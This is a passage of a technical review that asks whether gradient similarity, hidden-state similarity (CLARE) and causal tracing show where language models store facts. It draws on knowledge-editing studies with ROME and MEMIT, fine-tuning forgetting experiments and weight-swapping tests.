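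Other single-entity text seems to make an answer more likely regardless of the question. In the Warsaw and Prague case, the sentences that made "Warsaw" a more likely answer for Poland apparently also made it more likely, wrongly, for the Czech Republic. "Buenos Aires, October 23." probably works the same way. It could make "Buenos Aires" a more likely answer for the capital of Argentina, but also for the birthplace of someone from Madrid.

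The low precision may therefore be less of a failure than it appears, because gradient methods are supposed to find text that affects the answer, and much of that text may mention only one entity. But this also weakens the claim that gradients show where a fact is stored. If a dateline from Buenos Aires can rightly score high for a fact about Argentina, a high score doesn't mean that the text and the query use the same stored link between Argentina and its capital.

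One could test this by removing the highest-scoring single-entity sentences for one fact and retraining the model, then removing a random set of sentences about the same entity instead as a control. If the model lost that fact but still gave "Buenos Aires" correctly elsewhere, the highest-scoring sentences would have contributed something specific to the fact. If "Buenos Aires" became less likely as an answer to every question, they would only have made the model more likely to produce the word in general.

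## Do hidden-state similarities predict the same thing better?

Hidden-state similarity is better than GradSim at predicting how strongly an edit will disturb another fact, at least for the editing methods researchers have compared them on. It also takes much less compute, since it needs no gradients. But it can't predict whether the edit will make the other fact's answer more or less likely.

### A cosine that ignores the answer

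Baser and colleagues call their version of the measure CLARE. For each fact, they run the query through the model up to a chosen layer and take the hidden state at the last token of the subject. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity between their hidden states. They use the last layer that causal tracing marks as important for facts, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

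CLARE's score doesn't depend on the answer, so an edit that makes DiCaprio Syrian and one that makes him Canadian get the same score against any other fact. CLARE therefore corresponds roughly to the key side of a gradient product and leaves out the error signal.

CLARE also can't separate queries that begin with the same subject, because their hidden states at the subject are identical and the cosine is exactly 1. After an edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, this is a correct warning for the negated sentence, to which edits do carry over, but the score gives the same warning about his place of birth. (Many of the queries that Baser and colleagues used put the relation first, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is". The hidden state at the name can then include some information about the relation.)

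### The comparison with GradSim

Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, with one fact to edit and one control fact in each pair. They edited the facts with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT. They measured how much the model's output for the control fact changed in two ways: the length of the change in the model's logit vector, and the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer. The table shows the Spearman correlations with each score, averaged over the five editing methods.

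| Model | Measure of change | GradSim | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logits | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| GPT-J | Logits | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log-probability | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | Logits | 0.44 | 0.85 |

CLARE did better than GradSim in all 30 combinations of model, editing method and measure. CLARE's correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, and GradSim's from 0.31 to 0.69.

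The log-probability results are the fairer test, because we can't expect the gradient of one answer's probability to predict changes in the logits of tens of thousands of other tokens. Some logit changes, such as adding the same number to every logit, also have no effect on the probabilities.

Baser and colleagues picked pairs that covered a wide range of logit changes under AlphaEdit, which tends to raise correlations. In their full collection of 11,427 facts, most pairs have a CLARE score between 0.2 and 0.6, and they report that control facts barely change when the score is below about 0.7. So correlations in a random sample of pairs would probably be lower.

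They also compared hidden states from one well-chosen layer with the gradient of the whole model. The storage they report for GradSim matches one number per weight, including weights the edit never changes. The gradient in the edited layers alone might have done better.

A high CLARE score indicates that editing one fact may affect another, but it doesn't reliably predict that it will. In GPT-2 XL, changing the capital of Denmark to London hardly affected the answer "Stockholm" for Sweden (a change of 0.07 in log-probability), although the two facts had a CLARE score of 0.88. Baser and colleagues list this among several cases of high similarity with minimal effect, but some of the other effects they list are large. In one case the log-probability changed by 2.12, which means the answer's probability changed by a factor of about eight.

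Averaged over seven models, CLARE was 2.7 times as fast as GradSim and needed about a third of the peak memory. For Llama 3 8B, a hidden state takes up 16 kilobytes and a full gradient 32 gigabytes. Storing one per fact for all 11,427 facts would take about 190 megabytes for hidden states and 370 terabytes for gradients.

### Two results for the same measurement

Baser and colleagues also computed the hidden-state cosine at every layer and correlated it with the change in the logits. The layer identified by causal tracing was always within one percentage point of the best layer. Developers who haven't run causal tracing can use the layer a third of the way up the model, which was within 1.5 points of the best.

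However, the correlations in this layer sweep don't match those in the main comparison. The averages over the five editing methods are:

| Model | Main comparison | Layer sweep, same layer | Layer sweep, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-J | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Even for GPT-J, where the two analyses match closely, the correlation for MEMIT is 0.91 in the main comparison and 0.80 in the sweep. According to the paper, both analyses use the same pairs, models and editing methods, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The choice of layer can't explain it, because the Llama 3 figures in the main comparison are higher than those for any layer in the sweep. The two analyses may in fact have used different pairs or read the hidden state at different tokens, or one of the tables may contain an error.

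With the lower figures, CLARE's average correlation with the change in the logits on Llama 3 would be 48% higher than GradSim's instead of 93%, assuming the GradSim figures are right.

### Why edits spread to similar keys

The formula for a ROME edit explains much of CLARE's success. ROME looks for a matrix that returns the new value v* for the edited key k_e and changes the values of existing keys as little as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from the known solution,

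W_new = W + (v* − Wk_e)(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e),

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys. (The simpler formula for ROME given earlier is the special case in which C has no effect.) To find what the edit does to another fact, we multiply both sides by that fact's key, k_j:

change in the value for k_j = p (v* − Wk_e), with p = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e).

The vector v* − Wk_e is the change the edit makes to the fact it targets. Every other fact receives the same vector multiplied by its own p, so it receives the whole change if p is 1 and none of it if p is 0. This does not depend on the other fact's answer. These changes add up over a long series of edits, which Hu and colleagues consider the fundamental reason models eventually break down.

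All five editing methods in the comparison belong to this family. They write new values at the keys of the subject's last token, and CLARE compares hidden states at that same token, near the edited layers. The model computes its keys from these hidden states, so p is probably high when the CLARE score is high. CLARE's advantage therefore comes partly from how these methods work, and it might not carry over to other ways of changing a model.

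*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* offers some evidence that it wouldn't. ROME, MEMIT and the similar method PMET did much worse when several edits shared a subject, and therefore nearly the same key. Three methods that don't write new values at the subject's key, including fine-tuning, showed little difference, though they were also less effective overall, so their performance had less room to drop.

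The overlap p differs from the plain cosine because C⁻¹ discounts directions that many keys share. K-FAC applies the same kind of correction to the key half of a gradient product. As with the gradients in the curvature example, two keys can have a cosine of 0.98 and a p of 0, so editing one fact doesn't affect the other. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between the keys of 128 facts clustered around 90 degrees after the correction but not before it. It would be worth testing whether p predicts side effects better than CLARE does.

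A high p doesn't mean that two facts are related. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the embedding of the current token. Two subjects that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever comes before. Hu and colleagues found a p of 1.00 in that layer between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which both end in "1", and between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose names probably both end in the token "ovsky". If one edits Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer, the model also gives French for Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues suggest that these two facts are closely related, since both men were native speakers of Russian, but a shared last token is a simpler explanation and covers both pairs.

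### The direction of the change

Both outcomes that Baser and colleagues measured ignore the direction of change, which puts GradSim at a disadvantage. Suppose three control facts have gradient cosines of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 with the edited fact, and the log-probabilities of their answers change by 0.8, 0 and −0.8. GradSim predicts these changes perfectly, but without their signs the changes become 0.8, 0 and 0.8, and their correlation with GradSim drops to zero. Correlating the absolute value of GradSim with the absolute changes would be a fairer test. It isn't clear how much this would help, because that depends on how many of the 1,000 pairs have negative cosines.

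The sign matters when an edit is meant to have particular consequences. After an edit makes DiCaprio Syrian, "Arabic" should become more likely and "English" less likely as the answer to the same question. CLARE gives both answers the same score because the question is the same. GradSim can give them different scores, and Qin and colleagues found that GradSim correlated with how much more likely the correct new answer became.

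The sign also matters in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues prevented forgetting by freezing the weights where the gradients of known and new questions conflicted, and a hidden-state cosine can't identify those weights.

### Facts about the same subject

Key similarity can't explain which facts about an edited subject survive. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied this in small models that they trained from scratch on invented facts, so that they knew exactly what the models had learned. The facts linked 200 entities through 50 relations, and each query was one token for the subject and one for the relation. The models had 6, 12 or 24 layers and answered about 99% of the queries correctly before they were edited with ROME.

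After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for at least 99% of the facts that had the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject. For facts about the edited subject, they gave the right answer only 17% to 57% of the time. This fits the formula, since facts about the same subject have the most similar keys.

But the strength of the update doesn't fully account for the difference. Takahashi and colleagues calculated how strongly each edit acted on the keys of other facts. In one of the 24-layer models, the average strength was 5.9 for facts about the same subject and 4.7 for facts with the same relation. The update was about 80% as strong for the second group, yet 99.8% of that group's answers stayed the same, compared with 17% in the first group. One possible reason is that an answer changes only when the update is large enough to overcome that answer's lead over the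 alternatives, so a small difference in strength can determine whether it changes.

The subject comes first in these queries, so all facts that use the same name for it have the same key at that token. Their key similarity is always 1, which can't distinguish the facts that survive an edit from those that don't. The relation helps somewhat: in all six models, the facts that changed had relations more similar to the edited one than the facts that survived, with average cosines 0.03 to 0.11 higher. Gradients could do better than keys here, because when the keys are identical, the gradient cosine depends only on the error signals, but Takahashi and colleagues did not compute gradients.

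### New subjects that resemble old ones

Each fine-tuning step changes a layer by a product of an error signal and a key, so key overlap should affect forgetting in fine-tuning too. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues with invented places supports this. When the places had random identifiers for names, accuracy on known facts fell by 0 to 4 percentage points, whether the model learned 1,000 new facts or a million. When the names resembled real ones, the loss grew sharply with the number of new facts.

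Kaplan and colleagues then created two intermediate groups by replacing one or two tokens in the name-like names with tokens from identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-layer hidden states of the invented places and those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts from each group.

| Names of the new places | Average cosine with real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts (points) |
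|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The hidden-state cosine puts the four groups in the right order. But the experiment compares group averages, so it doesn't show that the model forgot the particular cities that most resembled the new places.

The cosine is also a poor measure of the amount of overlap. In the model of memory that Kaplan and colleagues propose, forgetting increases with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. If we use the cosines from the table as the overlap, a million identifiers give at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places the result can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they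 cost at most 4 points and the name-like places cost 10.3. Much of the 0.45 is probably a component that practically all names share, and one would have to remove it by subtracting the mean or applying C⁻¹. (Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict the order of the groups.)

The same overlap can also lead to different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. With 10,000 name-like places, this reduced forgetting from about 10 points to about 3, and the model still learned the new facts. The hidden states before training were the same in both cases, so a similarity computed from them would have predicted the same amount of forgetting.

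### How far the two measures agree

If hidden-state similarity and gradient similarity usually gave the same ranking, we could use whichever takes less compute. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared similar measures in *GRADIENTSPACE*, using 500 sentence pairs from a collection that people had rated for similarity of meaning. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sentences' input embeddings and between their gradients in Llama 2 7B. The gradients covered only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a model so that fine-tuning takes fewer computing resources.

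Sridharan and colleagues describe the correlation as poor but don't give a coefficient. Their comparison also differs from CLARE because it used general sentences rather than facts, and because input embeddings contain less context than hidden states from a middle layer.

Their other results suggest that the gradients carried useful additional information. They divided a mixed set of training examples into clusters and trained a separate set of LoRA weights on each cluster. On a mix of finance, stories, code and mathematics, Llama 2 7B reached 59.1% accuracy with clusters based on gradients and 53.3% with clusters based on input embeddings.

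But text representations predicted the gradient clusters well. One version of the system chose a cluster for each new input by comparing the input's text embedding with the average embedding of each cluster, with 95.1% accuracy. A small trained classifier reached 99.4%. Embeddings may therefore be enough to tell which broad type of training an example belongs to, even if they don't predict whether the gradients of two particular sentences will agree.

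### Which measure to use

A developer who wants to know which of thousands of facts a ROME-type edit would put at risk should use hidden states, or preferably the corrected key overlap p in the layer to be edited. To find out whether a particular answer will become more or less likely, the developer needs gradients. The developer could also use hidden states to pick out the facts at risk, then compute gradients only for those.

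Neither measure shows that a model uses the same information to produce two answers. Baser and colleagues describe a high CLARE score as a sign that the model stores both facts in similar subspaces. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship has a score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. They write that the fact "affects" these others, although they counted similar hidden states rather than measured changes. The facts with the most such connections in GPT-J are nearly all about actors and singers. The model probably represents famous names in similar sentences in similar ways, since it could hardly be using one stored item to answer a thousand questions about different people.

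## Does causal tracing agree about where facts are stored?

Causal tracing and gradients often point to the same layers, but this doesn't confirm that a model stores two particular facts together. Causal tracing examines one fact at a time and points to much the same layers for most facts. It also shows where a model carries a fact while computing an answer, which can differ from where one could change that answer.

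### Breaking an answer and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method together with ROME. To trace the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
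2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they use the noisy input again, but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one they saved. The model computes everything after that as usual.

The effect of a hidden state is the answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the effect is 0.4. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which hidden states affect the answer.

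Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs.

| What they restored | Where | Average effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
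| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the query, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

(An appendix gives a lower figure for the single hidden state, an average rise to 15.0%, which is an effect of about 6.5 points.)

As expected, the states just before the answer matter. The new finding was an effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, and most of that effect comes from the feed-forward part. But restoring the feed-forward output of a single layer did almost nothing, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The result therefore doesn't single out layer 17.

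Meng and colleagues also tested whether restored states need the middle feed-forward layers to affect the answer. They restored a hidden state at the subject's last token but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the query.

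The averages hide exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### From one fact to two

A large effect shows that a hidden state contains enough information to bring the answer back, but not which weights produced that information, since any earlier layer could have contributed. Restoring feed-forward outputs narrows this down to a group of layers, but the experiment changes only activations, not weights. It also doesn't compare facts with each other, so checking whether it agrees with gradient similarities takes a further step.

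One such step is to check whether the layers with large tracing effects also have large gradient scores. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports rank correlations between causal tracing and a gradient-based attribution score of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, both masked diffusion models. Switching off feed-forward layers gave similar layer profiles, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. All the scores covered overlapping windows of ten layers, which smooths the profiles and makes a high correlation easier to reach.

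Meng and colleagues found much less agreement with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the sensitivity of the answer to each hidden state. The resulting maps were scattered, and neither the end of the subject's name nor the middle feed-forward layers stood out. The two results come from different types of model, gradient scores and amounts of smoothing, so they don't contradict each other.

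We would learn little about pairs of facts even if the profiles agreed perfectly. The averaged profile has a peak in the middle layers because many unrelated facts do, so the capital of Poland and the developer of Windows could easily have matching profiles. The layer profiles that Qin and colleagues computed from gradients have the same weakness. One could subtract the average profile first and test whether pairs with similar remainders also have similar gradients, but the remainders may be unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the query. A difference of four layers between two facts could therefore be due to wording alone.

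One can also use causal tracing to choose the layer at which to compare the two facts, as Baser and colleagues do with hidden states. But their measure worked nearly as well at a layer chosen without tracing, so its success isn't evidence that tracing had found where the model stores the facts.

Repairing one query with a hidden state from another would be more direct, but we would learn nothing if both queries begin with the same name. For example, we could corrupt "DiCaprio" in the query about his language, then insert the state computed at his name in the query about his citizenship, but those two states would be identical. A more informative test would insert a state from a model edited to make DiCaprio Syrian and check whether the answer about his language becomes "Arabic". That is essentially a test for ripple effects, so causal tracing adds little to the editing experiments here.

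### Where a fact is carried and where it can be changed

ROME edits a middle feed-forward layer because causal tracing found strong effects there, and on average this choice works well. Meng and colleagues found that edits carried over to new wordings best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts in the middle feed-forward layers.

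Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the match also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to edit each fact in each of nine layers. If tracing finds the place where a fact can be changed, editing a layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect in that layer. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

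The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Someone who knows which layer is good to edit on average therefore learns almost nothing more about whether an edit will succeed by tracing the particular fact.

These figures need some caution, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than an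 additional 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing was most useful when the task was to fine-tune the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which resembles tracing itself. Even then, it explained only about 3% more.

Their explanation is that every layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose two layers, A and B, determine how much higher "Paris" scores than "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each layer contributes its weight times its key. Both keys are 1, and the weights are 3 for A and 0 for B.

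| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 0 |
| Lead after restoring only this layer's output | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient of the lead | 1 | 1 |
| New weight that makes the lead −1 | −1 | −4 |

Only layer A stores the fact, and causal tracing identifies that layer. But editing either layer can make the model answer "Rome", and the gradient is the same for both. The plain gradient therefore shows where an edit can change the answer, even if the model doesn't store the fact there. Two facts could have similar gradients in layer B only because editing that layer can change both answers.

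Attribution scores can avoid this problem because they often multiply the gradient by an activation or a weight. In the example, gradient times weight is 3 for A and 0 for B, which matches the tracing result. Even if such a score agrees with causal tracing in real models, GradSim may not, because it uses the gradient alone.

In the diffusion model LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two layer profiles. In Dream, another diffusion model, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. These correlations compare layer profiles rather than individual facts, so LLaDA's high value is compatible with the finding of Hase and colleagues that tracing doesn't help choose which layer to edit for an individual fact.

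A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited component held the information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness instead of single facts. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 7 billion weights, and shifting their outputs made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of shift in 16 random heads worked much worse, which seemed to confirm that the method had found the right location. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the changes to the heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough.

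Single facts could behave differently from truthfulness, which is a broad tendency that many heads may be able to influence. Still, the selected heads looked special under the crude edit, and a better edit removed most of the difference. An edit's success is evidence about where a fact is stored only if researchers put the same effort into editing control locations.

Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), which describes a new editing method, selects the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. This is reasonable if editing those layers works well on average, but it isn't evidence that each edited fact was stored there.

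### Facts written in some layers and read by others

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied weights directly in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They trained OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then asked it what language people speak in John Doe's city. To answer "Japanese", the model had to combine the new fact with what it had already learned about Tokyo.

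They distinguish three roles for components. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the query into an input that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved output into the answer, here by going from Tokyo to Japanese.

To find the informative components, they take the original model, swap in the fine-tuned weights of one component at a time, and measure how much the log-probability of "Japanese" rises. Doing this for every component takes a lot of computation, so in practice they estimate the rise as the dot product of two vectors: the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the component's weights, and the change in those weights during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had consisted of one small step of plain gradient descent, the estimate would be

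η (g_fact · g_implication),

with both loss gradients restricted to that component. It is a gradient similarity between a fact and its implication, split up by component, except that the actual weight change replaces one of the gradients.

For facts about where people live, the scores were high in early and middle feed-forward layers at the person's name, which agrees with causal tracing. The researchers then taught the model another kind of fact, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. For these questions, the high scores were in late layers at the end of the query.

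They tested both results by keeping some layers at their original weights, either freezing them during fine-tuning or resetting them afterwards. "Early" means the first 24 layers and "late" the last 8. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is best and random guessing gives about 9.5.

| Layers with new weights | Person's city | Language of that city | Mayor of the city | Mayor of the landmark's city |
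|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Late only (early frozen) | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Early only (late frozen) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Late only (early reset) | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Early only (late reset) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The scores correctly identified which layers mattered for each implication. This is good evidence that gradients can help find newly stored information, as long as the analysis keeps the layers separate and uses the actual weight change. This evidence doesn't extend to GradSim, which compares two gradients from a model not yet trained on the new fact.

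The table also shows that a model can learn a fact in layers where it can't use that fact to answer related questions. With the early layers frozen, the model named John Doe's city perfectly but mostly failed to give the city's language. Feng and colleagues explain in an earlier draft, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, that the components that infer the language from the city can't use a fact stored so late in the model.

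### What different layers mean for a similarity score

In the fully fine-tuned model, the answers "Tokyo" and "Japanese" both depend on the new link from John Doe to Tokyo, which is stored mainly in the early layers. "Japanese" also depends on the older link from Tokyo to Japanese, in the late layers. If both gradients are much larger in the late layers and point in unrelated directions there, the cosine for the whole model will be close to zero, even though both answers use the same new link. Computing separate cosines for the early and late layers would reveal the overlap.

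The mayor facts show the opposite problem. Resetting the late layers hardly affected the model's answers to the direct question about Tokyo's mayor, but it mostly failed when the question described Tokyo by its temple. The model had evidently stored the fact more than once, and the two questions relied on different copies. The questions might still have similar gradients because both have the answer "John Doe", so an edit to one copy could leave the other unchanged despite a high similarity score.

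A second weight-swapping test separates stored facts from the components that read them. Feng and colleagues invented a pairing of cities with animals, so that everyone linked to Tokyo, for example, was also linked to the tiger. They trained a model first on people's cities and then on their animals, and saved the weight change from the second stage. They then trained another copy of the original model on the same people with different cities, and added the saved change to that copy.

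With the saved change added, the second model mostly gave the animals that matched the new cities, and their average rank improved from 9.13 to 1.13. If the change had contained only memorised pairs of people and animals, the model should have given the old animals. In a control, the change came from a model that had learned the animals without first learning the cities, and the rank improved only to 8.38. The old animals also became more likely in the main test, with a rank of 3.30 instead of 8.55, so the saved change included some memorised pairs.

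Similar gradients could therefore come from a shared mechanism for reading facts rather than a shared fact. If two people live in Tokyo, the answers about their animals both depend on the link from Tokyo to the tiger, although the facts about where they live are separate. Changing that link would affect both answers, while moving one person to Paris should affect only that person's answer.

Whether such a reader exists depends on the order of training. When the model was trained on all the animals before any of the cities, it learned both but was much worse at inferring the animals of new people. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not use for new inferences. A model that correctly answers direct questions about two facts may therefore still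 be unable to connect them.

Feng and colleagues used short, artificial sentences and newly learned facts. The effects also appeared in three other models with 7 to 9 billion weights, but they were weaker and depended more on the training settings. Facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining may have more copies, and more components may read them.

### Tests on networks with known storage

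Gradient similarity would be easier to judge in a network where researchers already knew which weights hold which facts. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks for locating memorised text. In INJ, researchers know where the text is stored and can check whether a method finds that location. In DEL, they remove the neurons a method selects and check whether the model forgets the text. The methods could find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing them often damaged other memorised texts too. So if a model forgets two facts after the same neurons are removed, those facts don't necessarily share any information.

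In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment shared on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, Mayner compared similarity measures on small networks with known mechanisms. Mayner used each measure to group pieces of the networks' weights, then scored the groups against those mechanisms, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping pieces that are active on the same inputs scored 0.99 on average over 20 networks. A gradient measure that compares only the pieces' effects on the output scored −0.01, and a K-FAC measure that also takes the weights into account scored 0.25.

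Gradient measures don't fail in every test. When Mayner tested only whether a measure ranks pairs from the same mechanism above other pairs, which is closer to comparing two facts, the K-FAC measure scored 0.94 and joint activity scored 0.997, with 0.5 as chance. On another 27 artificial networks, the output-gradient measure did better than joint activity, scoring 0.36 for its groups while joint activity scored zero. The experiment compares pieces of networks rather than facts, so it can't settle whether GradSim works, but it does show that a measure can succeed on one set of known networks and fail on another.

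A test for facts could freeze some of a model's layers to restrict where it stores them. This should be possible because OLMo still learned all its new facts with only the last 8 layers trainable. Researchers could build three kinds of pairs, matched for subject, answer words and length, and compute each pair's gradient similarity. They would then remove the weights that hold one fact and, in a separate run, change the stored item itself, for example from Tokyo to Paris.

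| How the model stores the pair | After removing the weights | After changing the stored item |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | One answer fails | One answer changes |
| Same weights, separate items | Both answers fail | One answer changes |
| One common item | Both answers fail | Both answers change |

Removal alone can't distinguish the last two rows, so the second intervention is necessary. If gradient similarity reveals shared information, it should be clearly higher for pairs that share one item than for pairs that only use the same weights. Researchers would also have to look for extra copies, because if the model still gives the answer after the removal, the answer may have come from another layer, as John Doe's city did when the late layers were reset.
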